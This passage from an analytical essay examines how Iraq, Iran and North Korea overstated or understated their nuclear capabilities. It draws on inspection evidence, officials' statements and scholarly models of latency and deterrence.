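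Orders to cooperate did not always work either. In early 2003 Husam Muhammad Amin al-Yasin, who ran Iraq's dealings with the inspectors, spent hours pleading with his staff to do as they were told, and some still refused. Other employees had hidden documents and centrifuge designs, sometimes in their own gardens. Some hoped to profit from them, and others were waiting for the government to fall. A minister could therefore have signed a false statement that Iraq had handed over all its weapons documents while believing it was true.

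Ignorance inside the government also caused errors in the other direction. Saddam told a closed meeting in the late 1990s that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw", but some of his senior officials did not believe him. For months after the invasion, several still thought Iraq might have hidden WMD, though they insisted they had no direct knowledge of any. A foreign intelligence service that had recruited one of these men could have received an honest report that greatly overstated Iraq's capability.

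### Why nobody believed a true denial

In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was hiding things more to keep its future options open than out of fear of revealing past offences. This was reasonable at the time, because Saddam had at first ordered his scientists to resume work on enriching uranium and Iraq had just been caught lying. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge programme, thought that by 1993 the deception no longer had much to do with preserving the nuclear programme. But the CIA did not change its judgment as Iraq's behaviour changed.

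A simple calculation shows how hard it was for Iraq to change analysts' minds. Suppose analysts think there is an 80 percent chance that Iraq has hidden weapons. A denial alone doesn't change that estimate. Now suppose inspectors search and find nothing. If they would normally find half of all hidden arsenals, the estimate should fall to 67 percent. If analysts think Iraq hides weapons so well that inspectors would find only one arsenal in ten, it falls only to 78 percent.

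The 1995 disclosures therefore harmed Iraq even though they were largely honest. They included biological bombs and missile warheads that the UN had not suspected, which showed that Iraq had hidden important things from inspectors for four years. In a 2006 review excerpted by Time, the CIA wrote that Iraq's "clumsy but genuine" moves toward openness had seemed to confirm that it could conceal banned programmes. In another passage, quoted by PJ Media (2012), the CIA admitted that its analysts had spent too little time considering whether Iraq had changed. The CIA concluded that what Iraq was saying by the end of 1995 was mostly accurate.

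By the time inspectors returned in 2002, even Iraq's precautions made it look guilty. Officials feared that traces of abandoned weapons programmes would set off a false alarm, so they ordered staff to clean sites before inspections and never to mention nerve gas in their messages. American intelligence intercepted some of these messages, and Secretary of State Colin Powell presented them to the UN in February 2003 as evidence of a cover-up. The officials who compiled Iraq's December 2002 declaration also removed some historical details that had appeared in earlier ones, in case anyone treated them as new violations. The omissions made the declaration look less complete than its predecessors.

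Iraq needed evidence that outsiders could check, but it had destroyed much of that evidence in 1991. In the last weeks before the war, Saddam's scientific adviser, Amir al-Saadi, suggested ways to settle the remaining questions about what Iraq had destroyed. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, thought these methods could have worked within months.

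## Iran: does looking close to a bomb deter or invite attack?

Iraq denied having weapons that other governments believed it had. In 2024, Iranian officials instead said publicly that they could easily build a nuclear bomb but did not intend to. Until June 2025, few disputed the most important part of this capability, because inspectors measured how much uranium Iran had enriched. Foreign governments disagreed about what Iran meant to do with the uranium, and Iranians debated whether being close to a bomb made them safer.

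### Latency, hedging and the threat to build

Nuclear latency is the ability of a country without nuclear weapons to build one. A country with a uranium mine and a research reactor has a little latency. One with large enrichment plants, suitable missiles and expertise in the necessary explosives has a great deal, and is called a threshold state. Brewer (2026) stresses in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* that latency describes capability rather than intent, since many countries have some latency and show no sign of wanting a bomb. Hedging means deliberately keeping open the option to build a weapon without building one. Brewer, who used to analyse Iran for American military intelligence, counts Iran as a hedger from 2003, when it halted a secret weapons programme and began to concentrate on enrichment.

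Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium atom that a bomb needs. About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. Starting with 1,000 atoms, a plant that lost no uranium-235 would have to remove about 988 of the other atoms to reach 60 percent, but only about 4 more to reach the 90 percent normally used in weapons. This is why a stock enriched to 60 percent worries other governments. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (Zimmt, 2026), a study for an Israeli institute, estimates that in June 2025 Iran could have gone from 60 to 90 percent in less than two weeks. Iran was probably still a few months from a working weapon.

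The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, whose work Brewer summarises, describes three ways in which a state without a bomb might use latency to deter an attack. In deterrence by proliferation, it threatens to build nuclear weapons if attacked. In deterrence by delayed attack, it threatens to build them and then use them against the attacker. The third is deterrence by doubt, the policy often attributed to Saddam. These strategies call for different official claims, because a state that threatens to build a bomb gains by displaying its plants and uranium, whereas one that relies on doubt needs to hide at least some of them.

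Fuhrmann thinks latency can deter only if the state can produce the material for a bomb, has a lot at stake, and is not clearly trying to build one. Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, warns that too much latency makes bargaining harder. A threat to build a bomb wins a concession only if the rival believes that the state will build it if refused and won't if satisfied. More latency makes the threat easier to believe but the promise to hold back harder to believe.

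Suppose a state demands relief from sanctions. A rival would lose 20 points by granting it and 100 points if it faced a nuclear-armed state. If the rival bombed the nuclear programme, it would lose 30 points, and there would still be a 30 percent chance that the state built a weapon. The probabilities below are invented.

| Latency | Chance of a bomb if the rival refuses | Chance if it concedes | Loss from refusing | Loss from conceding | Loss from bombing |
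|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 1% | 5 | 21 | At least 30 |
| Middle | 50% | 10% | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| High | 90% | 75% | 90 | 95 | 60 |

The rival ignores the state with low latency, makes a deal with the one with medium latency and bombs the one with high latency. If the high-latency state could convince the rival that a concession would reduce the chance of a bomb to 10 percent, the rival would lose only 30 by conceding and would prefer that to bombing. Volpe's argument is mainly about winning concessions, but he suggests that the same problem may affect deterrence. He puts the most useful level of latency at the ability to produce bomb material, and Iran was well past that point by 2023.

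### The denials before 2024

Iranian leaders were less guarded during the war with Iraq in the 1980s. In June 1988 Mohsen Rezaei, who commanded the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, wrote to the country's leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, listing what Iran would need to win. According to Zimmt, the list included a significant quantity of "laser and nuclear weapons". Several leaders also suggested publicly in the late 1980s that Iran might build a bomb.

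Such remarks then almost disappeared, probably because the leadership realised they would increase foreign pressure. For decades afterwards, officials said the nuclear programme was for energy. They also cited a religious decree by Khomeini's successor, Ali Khamenei, that forbade nuclear weapons. But Zimmt writes that Khamenei always believed a threshold capability would deter Iran's enemies. In October 2015 former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani told an Iranian website that the country had wanted the option of a weapon in case it ever needed one, though he said it had never planned to use that option.

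Iran's claim that it was not working on a bomb was false while the secret weapons programme was running and broadly true after 2003, although some research with possible military uses continued. Its claim that the nuclear programme was only about energy understated its intentions even after 2003, because it left out Iran's hedge of keeping the option to build a bomb. The understatement view predicts this error, since Iran had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections.

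### Advertising the threshold in 2024

Iranian officials became much more open about their nuclear capability after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and the war in Gaza spread to Iran's allies. Brewer and Zimmt record the officials' statements from 2024.

| Date | Speaker and setting | On capability | On intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Mohammad Eslami, head of the atomic energy organisation, on television | Iran does not lack the ability, and already has the deterrence it needs | Weapons of mass destruction have never been part of its doctrine |
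| February | Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of the organisation, on television | Iran has all the components, as if it had made a car's engine and gearbox | Each component serves its own purpose |
| April | The Revolutionary Guards officer in charge of defending nuclear sites, repeated by Iranian news agencies | | Iran may rethink its doctrine if Israel attacks or threatens those sites |
| May | Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, in public | | Iran has not decided to build a bomb, but would change its doctrine if its existence were at stake |
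| August | Kharrazi | Iran is gaining experience with different machines and set-ups | It has decided so far not to enrich above 60 percent |
| Late October or early November | Kharrazi, in public | Iran has the technical means to build a bomb, and only Khamenei's position prevents it | A threat to its existence would still change the doctrine |
| 2 November | Khamenei, answering a question at a gathering of students | | Iran will do whatever is necessary to prepare itself against the United States |

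Days after the officer's warning in April, the foreign ministry said that nuclear weapons had no place in Iran's doctrine. Speakers thus claimed that Iran could build a bomb but denied that it intended to, or said that its intentions depended on what Israel did. The treaty helps explain this, because it forbids members without nuclear weapons to make them but doesn't forbid enriching uranium under inspection. An Iranian official could therefore boast to rivals about what the treaty allowed and, in the same interview, deny to inspectors what it banned. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a speaker can't tell two audiences opposite things in public. Iranian officials partly avoided that problem because one claim was about capability and the other about intention.

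Iranian officials' claims about uranium were roughly accurate, since Iran could have made enough weapons-grade material for a first bomb within weeks. Salehi's comparison to a car was probably an overstatement, because until mid-2024 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a device it could test.

Brewer argues that Tehran saw its threshold status as an asset at this stage, citing its actions as well as its statements. In November 2023, immediately after the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ended a meeting without censuring Iran, the country again sped up its production of uranium enriched to 60 percent. It also reconnected some centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, in an arrangement that made weapons-grade enrichment easier. The same arrangement had probably helped produce small amounts of uranium enriched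 to 84 percent in January 2023.

Events may have encouraged this confidence. Iran-backed groups attacked American forces 19 times in ten days in October 2023 before the United States struck back, and the total had passed 170 by early February 2024. Western diplomats told Brewer that Washington discouraged its allies from censuring Iran that winter because it feared Iran would expand its nuclear programme and escalate in the region. However, Iran slightly reduced its stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent between January and March 2024, so it may already have worried about pushing too far.

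The threats became explicit in April. On 1 April Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Syria, killing seven Revolutionary Guards officials, and on 13 April Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel. The officer gave his warning while Iran was waiting for Israel's response. On 19 April Israel destroyed air-defence equipment that protected a nuclear site, but did not strike the site itself. This was milder than the retaliation Israel had promised, and Brewer thinks Iranian officials may have concluded that their threats had worked. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said after a visit in May that Iranian officials seemed pleased to be taken seriously "as a nuclear and a missile power".

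### Treating the threshold as a vulnerability

Iran's position then deteriorated quickly. In July Israel killed Hamas's political leader in Tehran. In September it killed the leadership of Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in Lebanon, and destroyed about two-thirds of the group's rockets and missiles. Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel on 1 October but did little damage. On 26 October Israel destroyed twelve mixers that Iran used to make missile fuel, along with all of its most capable air-defence systems.

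Brewer finds that Iranian leaders made fewer nuclear threats in October than in April. An attack on the nuclear sites probably looked more likely in October, so leaders who still thought that such threats protected them would have had reason to make more. Between Iran's missile attack and Israel's reply, the closest things to a threat were a call by 39 of the 290 members of parliament for a new defence doctrine and an anonymous quotation in a Russian outlet. The head of the nuclear programme told Iranian journalists that leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty would need a decision by parliament, then approval by another body, and would still allow 90 days for negotiation. Brewer and Zimmt date Kharrazi's last warning differently, but neither puts it before 26 October, so it came too late to deter that day's strikes.

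At the same time, Iran supported efforts to arrange a ceasefire in Gaza and said it was open to a new nuclear agreement. It also played down the damage from the October strikes, suggesting that Israel had hit only a handful of air-defence sites. That claim overstated Iran's surviving strength, but Iran seems to have made it to reduce the pressure to retaliate. A state may therefore overstate its military strength to avoid a fight rather than to frighten a rival.

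Iran was meanwhile doing more in secret. Around March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence agencies detected Iranian scientists working on computer models, conventional explosives and metals in ways that could help them build a weapon. By July, the American agencies had dropped their standard statement that Iran was not doing the key work. In late 2024 or early 2025, Iran reportedly began to look into a crude device that it could build faster. So Iranian officials had more to hide after they toned down their public claims than when they were boasting. Israel knew about the work, so the quieter tone did little to reassure it. Brewer considers the work a key factor in Israel's decision to attack in June 2025.

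The change in tone may also have come from a change of president. Ebrahim Raisi died in a helicopter crash in May 2024, and his successor, Masoud Pezeshkian, was more moderate. Brewer accepts that this probably contributed to the diplomacy, but thinks the leadership as a whole had also recognised its weakness. He relies on public statements, American intelligence assessments and conversations with foreign officials, and he believes that some of the threats made in April were uncoordinated. No Iranian government records are available to test his account. Iraqi government records undermined a theory about Saddam's motives that had also seemed to fit his public behaviour.

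### Why the threat to build a bomb failed

Brewer concludes that Iran's programme invited attack rather than deterring it, though he credits it with some early successes. Fear of nuclear expansion helped protect Iran from censure at the IAEA until June 2024, when Britain, France and Germany decided to pursue censure with or without the United States. That fear also contributed to American restraint towards Iran's allies, until one of their attacks killed three American soldiers in January 2024. But it never stopped Israel from striking targets inside Iran.

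The best evidence that Iran's latency ever deterred Israel is that Israel did not attack the enrichment plants in October 2024. Brewer attributes this mainly to pressure from the Biden administration, which wanted to avoid a wider war. Israel bombed those plants eight months later, when the Trump administration was willing to let it. But American officials had earlier urged restraint partly because an attack might lead Iran to leave the treaty or build a weapon. Iran's latency may therefore have protected it indirectly, by worrying the United States, on which Israel depended.

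Brewer treats the case as a test of Fuhrmann's theory. Iran could produce bomb material, had a great deal at stake, and did not have an unambiguous weapons programme, since American and Israeli intelligence agencies agreed that Khamenei had not ordered a bomb. On this reading, Iran met all three of the theory's conditions and deterrence should have worked. A defender of the theory could reply that Iran's secret research left too little ambiguity to meet the third condition. Brewer says that at such high latency, governments that feel threatened may stop caring about the difference between preparing to build a bomb and building one.

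A threat to build a weapon, unlike a threat to use an existing one, takes time to carry out. If Iran needed less than two weeks to produce the uranium but months to build the bomb, an attacker with good intelligence could expect to see the work begin and destroy it before it was finished. Israel had excellent intelligence on Iran, and may also have doubted that Iran would carry out its threat. Volpe's problem made matters worse, since Iran could not credibly promise to stay below the threshold while its scientists were quietly working on weapons.

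However, other things besides latency changed between 2023 and 2025. Iran was losing the allies and air defences that had made it dangerous to attack, Israel was willing to take greater risks after October 2023, and the United States had a new president. We therefore can't tell from this case whether the same nuclear programme would have invited an attack on a country with strong conventional forces. The second war makes the verdict harder to generalise, because having less latency did not make Iran safe. By Brewer's account, the strikes of June 2025 eliminated Iran's ability to build a bomb quickly, but in February 2026 the United States and Israel launched a larger attack, which aimed to topple the government. It followed widespread protests in Iran and concern that the country was rebuilding its military.

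### Two wars and a missing stockpile

By Zimmt's figure, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before the strikes of June 2025. That stock would contain about 264 kilograms of uranium-235. In twelve days Israel, later joined by the United States, destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Brewer writes that the stock survived in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach. Inspectors can't confirm this, because Iran has not said what happened to the uranium or let them back into the bombed sites.

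The next war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli attacks on Tehran and other cities. Iran replied with missiles and drones and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil exports. On 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding on ending the war, which gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. They missed the 17 August deadline, and further clashes left the future of the talks unclear, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Iran blends dialogue efforts with shows of defiance at Doha Forum* reported that in December Iran still based its demands on the memorandum, which it calls the Islamabad Agreement.

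In November 2026 the IAEA again asked Iran for access, which it called "critical", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the agency's only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never opened to inspectors. The agency therefore knows the plant exists but cannot check whether its contents match what Iran has reported.

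While inspectors were measuring Iran's uranium, rivals could be fairly confident that none of it had gone into a bomb. Iran could threaten to build one, but could hardly deter them by leaving them unsure whether it already had one. Now that the stock is missing, rivals can't rule out a hidden weapon, and even a small chance of one might make them hesitate. But Iran could also be refusing inspections to hide new work, to conceal how little uranium it has left, or to keep an enemy from learning where to strike, so the refusal doesn't show whether its claims now overstate or understate what it has.

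Doubt carries the same danger here as in Jelnov and colleagues' model, where the enemy wants to destroy the weapon itself. In September 2026 Trump threatened to attack Pickaxe Mountain, where Iran had been speeding up construction of an underground site, if the United States detected activity there. A Revolutionary Guards spokesman replied that he could not say whether there was anything inside, but that Iran would defend itself, according to RT en Español's *Ahora es una pregunta legítima* (2026). His answer might make an attacker wonder whether the mountain was worth a raid, but it might equally suggest that the site held something worth bombing.

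### What officials have said since the strikes

The first war made it easier for Iranians to call openly for a bomb. In September 2025, 71 members of parliament wrote to the president and the Supreme National Security Council demanding that Iran develop nuclear weapons. The next month Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei, said on Iranian television that if he could return to his time as defence minister, which began in the 1990s, he would support building one. Zimmt takes this as further evidence that the leadership was rethinking its doctrine. Taken literally, the remark also suggests that Iran had not been trying to build a bomb in those years. But according to Brewer, Iran ran a secret weapons programme until 2003, so Shamkhani may have been misleading viewers about the past even if he was candid about what he now wanted.

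By September 2026 Rezaei, the commander who had asked for nuclear weapons in 1988, was secretary of the Supreme National Security Council. He told Al Jazeera that Iran was still committed to Khamenei's decree. But he added that "we do not know what will happen in the future", and that a decision to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would depend on American behaviour, Xinhua reported. PressTV, Iran's English-language broadcaster, put both messages in its headline, *Iran’s nuclear doctrine not changed, but NPT withdrawal possible* (2026).

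Khamenei had died by then, which weakened any assurance based on his decree. In November a senior Iranian general said that religious rulings on nuclear weapons could change (Goldberg, 2026, *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?*). Even if Khamenei had been sincere about the ban, foreign governments would still have to ask whether his successor would keep it.

On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints and oversees the supreme leader, issued a statement on the treaty and the country's doctrine. In the English version from the Iranian news agency Tasnim, *Revising Iran’s Defense Doctrine Inevitable* (2026), the assembly called for Iran to revise the doctrine and consider leaving the treaty. In the Associated Press account carried by Naharnet, *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026), the assembly said Iran needed to review both the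 doctrine and its membership in the treaty. A review may leave a policy unchanged, so the statement sounds more threatening in English with "revise" than with "review".

Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi was more cautious. He told the state-run Iran Daily that the doctrine had not changed and that Russia and China opposed changing it, according to Naharnet's *Iran says allies China, Russia oppose change in nuclear doctrine* (2026). On 5 December he told an international audience at the Doha Forum that nothing had changed so far, but that Iranians were now debating the doctrine. He said that belonging to the treaty and signing a nuclear agreement in 2015 had not protected the country's facilities. RT en Español reported that, when asked whether Iran might leave the treaty, he replied that he was not saying so, but that the question had become legitimate. One newspaper in the region headlined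 its report *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine* (Ghanem, 2026).

The bluntest of these statements came from Shamkhani on Iranian television and from the clerics, while Rezaei and Araghchi gave foreigners a mixture of reassurance and warning. This seems to give some support to the view that claims depend on the audience, but the speakers also hold different offices and may simply disagree, and foreign journalists translated all the statements anyway. Zimmt adds that some officials who publicly doubt the value of a bomb may be trying to hide a move towards one, though he thinks at least part of the debate is genuine.

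The subject of the claims has also changed. In 2024 officials boasted about components and machines. The statements reported since the second war are mostly about the doctrine and the treaty, and leave open how much of the capability survives. This makes sense for a government that wants concessions but has lost much of what it used to display, because it can still threaten to change its intentions, which outsiders cannot inspect.

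### The argument that Iran should have built the bomb

Iranian advocates of a bomb agree with Brewer that the threshold strategy failed, but they conclude that Iran should have built a weapon. In their view, Iran suffered most of the consequences of a weapons programme, including sanctions and air strikes, without getting the protection of a weapon. Zimmt collects the examples they use. Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, and rebels overthrew him with Western help eight years later. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil in return for security promises, and Russia later invaded. Saddam was overthrown without a bomb, and no one has invaded North Korea, which has one. An article on an Iranian website, since removed, also cited a remark by Trump in August 2025 that the United States would not go to war with a nuclear-armed country.

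Other Iranians doubt that a bomb would have protected them. In an Iranian newspaper in October 2024, Mostafa Naseri pointed out that nuclear-armed India and Pakistan still fight each other, and that Israel's nuclear weapons had not stopped Iran from firing missiles at it twice that year. He thought real deterrence also required conventional forces, diplomacy and a stable country. According to Zimmt, since the 2026 war many in Tehran have come to see control of the Strait of Hormuz as their main strategic asset. Iran has shown that it can use the strait, so the threat is believable without an inspection or a nuclear test.

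The advocates' examples also leave out countries that were attacked before they had a bomb. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Even if a finished weapon would have protected Iran, it would first have had to survive the period when others could see it building one. Iran's leaders stopped the secret programme in 2003 partly because they feared an attack, and Zimmt thinks the same fear kept Khamenei from ordering a bomb before June 2025.

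Ahmad Naderi, a senior member of parliament, has proposed that Iran leave the treaty, adopt a policy of ambiguity and eventually carry out a nuclear test. Iran would have strong reasons to hide its progress during the first two steps, because an enemy could still stop it, but it would want everyone to know about a successful test. Its denials would therefore be least trustworthy in the months before the test, and they might be worded the same way as when they were true.

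## North Korea: how claims changed once it had the bomb

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, accepted inspections in 1992, and left in January 2003, a step Iran has only debated. It then bargained with five other governments over giving up its weapons, but abandoned those talks in 2009. If a state understates its capabilities while it wants the rewards of compliance and overstates them once it stops caring about those rewards, North Korea's claims should have become inflated in 2003, modest again during the talks, and inflated once more after 2009.

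### How inspectors caught a false declaration in 1992

On 4 May 1992, North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material. That month, an official publicly disclosed for the first time that the country had made plutonium, and described the work as a study of peaceful nuclear power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *North Korea Says It Made Plutonium*. David Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, puts the declared amount at about 100 grams, too little for even a crude bomb. North Korea said it had separated all of this plutonium in a single operation in 1990, from a few damaged fuel rods.

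A reactor makes plutonium inside its uranium fuel. A separate plant then dissolves the fuel and extracts the plutonium, leaving radioactive waste. Inspectors took samples of North Korea's plutonium and waste, and wiped the insides of the sealed cabinets where workers had handled the purified plutonium. Laboratories in Europe and the United States compared the samples with the declaration.

One way to date the separation of plutonium is to compare the amounts of americium-241 and plutonium-241 in a sample. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium-241 in about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again. For every 100 atoms of remaining plutonium-241, there are about 5 atoms of americium after one year, 10 after two and 16 after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the wipes should have given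 the same date, but they pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

The laboratories also measured plutonium-240, which makes up a larger share of the plutonium the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. That share should be the same in plutonium and waste from the same rods. The shares did not match, so North Korea must have processed other rods too. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea claimed, so it would have contained more plutonium.

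The samples could show that the declaration was wrong, but not by how much. If the extra plutonium came from a small research reactor, it amounted to a few tens of grams at most. If it came from the main reactor at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, it could have been several kilograms. *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) left both possibilities open. Albright used intelligence as well as inspection results to estimate that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms, 60 to 130 times what it had declared. But he warned that such estimates might be too high, because no analyst wanted to be the one to underestimate North Korea's plutonium.

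North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought this kind of explanation might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not for the measurements from the cabinets.

The waste itself might have settled the matter. Satellite photographs showed two likely waste sites, which an American official said had been disguised shortly before inspections began. At one, workers had covered the concrete structure with soil and landscaped it. At the other, they had pushed earth against the lower floor of a two-storey building so that it appeared to have only one. Inspectors visited this building in September 1992, before they received the photographs, and saw no sign of a basement.

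When inspectors asked to return and take samples, North Korea refused. It had earlier invited the agency to visit any site it liked, but now said that these were military sites and that the request relied on another country's spying. The timing of the disguise makes concealed waste the more likely explanation, though a state might also refuse in order to protect a real military site. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal in June. The following spring it unloaded the reactor so quickly that inspectors could not select the fuel rods that would have shown whether it had replaced the fuel since 1986. The true amount of plutonium therefore remained in dispute.

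### The disputed admission of October 2002

Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two new reactors. It could also make bomb material by enriching uranium, which is easier to hide because it needs no reactor.

On 4 October 2002, American diplomats left a meeting in Pyongyang believing that Vice Foreign Minister Kang Sok-ju had admitted to a secret enrichment programme. North Korean officials said he had not, and later gave the Korean text of his remarks to a visiting American delegation that included the nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker. Hecker's *Visit to the Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center in North Korea* (2004) describes a gap between what one side believed it had said and what the other believed it had heard.

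Later evidence suggests that North Korea probably had an enrichment programme, but it doesn't show that Kang admitted to it. The Americans treated his words as an admission anyway, and the fuel oil deliveries ended. North Korean officials could reasonably have concluded that even an ambiguous remark about enrichment would bring serious penalties.

### The plutonium in a jar

North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month. It then announced that it had extracted plutonium from the 8,000 fuel rods it had kept in storage under the Agreed Framework. In January 2004 it took Hecker's delegation to Yongbyon. Hecker thought North Korean officials wanted an independent witness because they suspected Washington did not believe them.

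Hecker's hosts showed him the pool that had held the 8,000 rods. When he pointed out that some of the canisters were still closed, they let him choose one at random and open it under water, and it was empty. They then brought out a wooden box holding two glass jars, which they said contained 150 grams of plutonium powder and 200 grams of plutonium metal. The jar of metal felt heavy and slightly warm in an unheated building, and a radiation detector registered a count near the box. Hecker could not confirm that the metal was plutonium, or that it came from the rods, but everything he observed was consistent with the claim.

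The hosts' figures were also consistent with each other. The hosts said that the plant could process 375 kilograms of uranium a day and had processed about 50 tonnes between mid-January and the end of June 2003. At that rate, the work would have taken 133 of the roughly 165 days available. This doesn't prove that the plant ran, but someone inventing the story would have needed to get the arithmetic right. The rods could have yielded 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium.

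Selective display lets a state prove that it has at least what the visitor sees, without revealing what else it has, if anything. Hecker did not see the equipment for making plutonium metal, the waste stores or anyone who designed weapons. Officials asked whether the visit had convinced him that the country had a nuclear "deterrent". His answer was less firm than they had hoped. He said that a deterrent would require plutonium metal, a working device and a way to deliver it, and that he had seen evidence only of the metal.

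Vice Minister Kim Gye Gwan twice told the visitors that the United States might use their findings as a reason to attack. North Korea had not yet tested a bomb, so if it had worried only about a preventive attack, it should have kept the jars hidden. But it also wanted to sell a freeze of its programme, and Kim told the delegation that they would see at Yongbyon how important a freeze would be.

On the same trip, Kim denied that North Korea had any facilities, equipment or scientists devoted to making highly enriched uranium. Officials also repeated their claim that they had separated only about 60 grams of plutonium in 1990. They said that waste from the 2003 operation had mixed with the 1990 waste, which would make the claim harder to check. So after leaving the treaty, North Korea advertised the plutonium it had recovered openly but still denied activities that would have shown it had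 cheated earlier. This resembles Iraq's cheater's dilemma, although North Korea had already left the agreement.

### What the 2008 declaration left out

The talks with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea gave North Korea new reasons to look compliant. Under a 2007 agreement, it would disable its plutonium facilities and provide a "complete and correct" declaration of its nuclear activities in exchange for energy aid and relief from some American sanctions (Nikitin 2011). In June 2008, it submitted the declaration and blew up the reactor's cooling tower. The demolition was highly visible, but Hecker later estimated that North Korea could resume plutonium production within about six months.

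North Korea declared an amount of separated plutonium near the bottom of the range that Albright's institute thought possible, according to Global Security Newswire. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons* (Nikitin 2010) gives an outside estimate of 30 to 50 kilograms. A figure near the bottom of such a wide range may be too low, but it may equally be correct.

North Korea's most puzzling claim was that it used just 2 kilograms of plutonium in its first nuclear test, in October 2006. Albright's institute had estimated 5. He thought that using only 2 was very difficult but not impossible, and would have produced a small explosion. A country that needs less plutonium for each bomb can make more bombs. With 30 kilograms, it could make fifteen at 2 kilograms each, but only six at 5. If the figure was false, it understated the material used and overstated the designers' skill.

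The declaration did not list any weapons or admit to enriching uranium. US negotiators accepted a separate confidential document in which North Korea acknowledged American concerns about enrichment without confirming them. Inspectors could therefore have verified all the declared plutonium without learning anything about uranium enrichment, the other route to a bomb.

### The centrifuge hall

After a rocket launch and a second nuclear test in 2009, North Korea expelled inspectors again and announced that it would build its own reactor and make the enriched fuel for it. Few outsiders took this seriously, but in November 2010 North Korea showed Hecker two long halls of centrifuges from an observation deck. *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) says he had expected a few small groups of machines at most. The chief engineer said there were 2,000.

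Hecker had been in the same building in February 2008, to check that North Korea had disabled the equipment for making reactor fuel rods. On all six of his earlier trips to the country, officials had denied enriching uranium. They now said they had started building the plant in April 2009. Iran had taken about 20 years to reach a similar scale, so the North Koreans had almost certainly been working on enrichment while they denied it. Hecker believed they had started perhaps in the 1970s or 1980s and sped up with Pakistani help in the 1990s.

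Hecker could not check that the centrifuges were running. If they had the capacity his hosts claimed, they could have made up to 2 tonnes of reactor fuel a year or, if connected differently, up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. His hosts said they were making only reactor fuel. When Hecker said foreigners would worry about bombs, a senior official answered that "they can think what they want".

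This was a new attitude towards inspectors, but officials did not go from understating what they had to overstating it. They had denied having an enrichment programme when they probably had one. They then said they had 2,000 centrifuges, and visitors saw a hall large enough to make this credible. The plant was also much bigger than Hecker and most other analysts had estimated. "No one believed us," his hosts told him about their announcement the year before. Others had rejected that true claim because of North Korea's earlier false denials, much as they had rejected Iraq's true denials because of its earlier lies.

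### Four tests and the claims about them

Outsiders can't enter North Korea's test tunnels, but they can measure the shaking from a test and sometimes collect radioactive debris. North Korea announced in February 2005 that it had made nuclear weapons, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a US government research report. It tested one on 9 October 2006, after reportedly telling China to expect a yield of about 4 kilotons, equivalent to 4,000 tonnes of TNT. A week after the test, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2006) announced that air samples confirmed a nuclear explosion and that its yield was less than 1 kiloton.

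The forecast was therefore at least four times too high, but it was probably not a lie. North Korea had little to gain from privately promising China a figure that foreign measurements would disprove within days. A design that performed badly would explain the error better. The bomb may also have used an unusually small amount of plutonium, as North Korea later claimed. North Korea tested again in May 2009. American and other foreign experts estimated the yield at 1.5 to 8 kilotons, and most settled on 4 to 5, according to the Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Development and Diplomacy* (2009). An early Russian government statement put it at 20 kilotons, a far larger overstatement than any North Korea is known to have made about this test.

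The January 2016 claim was more clearly inflated. North Korea announced that it had successfully tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses an ordinary nuclear explosion to set off a second stage and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb of 2006. The US Geological Survey measured a magnitude of 5.1, the same as for the 2013 test, which North Korea had not described as a hydrogen bomb test. The White House said its initial analysis did not match the claim. North Korea might have added some hydrogen fuel to a smaller bomb to increase its yield, in which case the announcement exaggerated a real advance.

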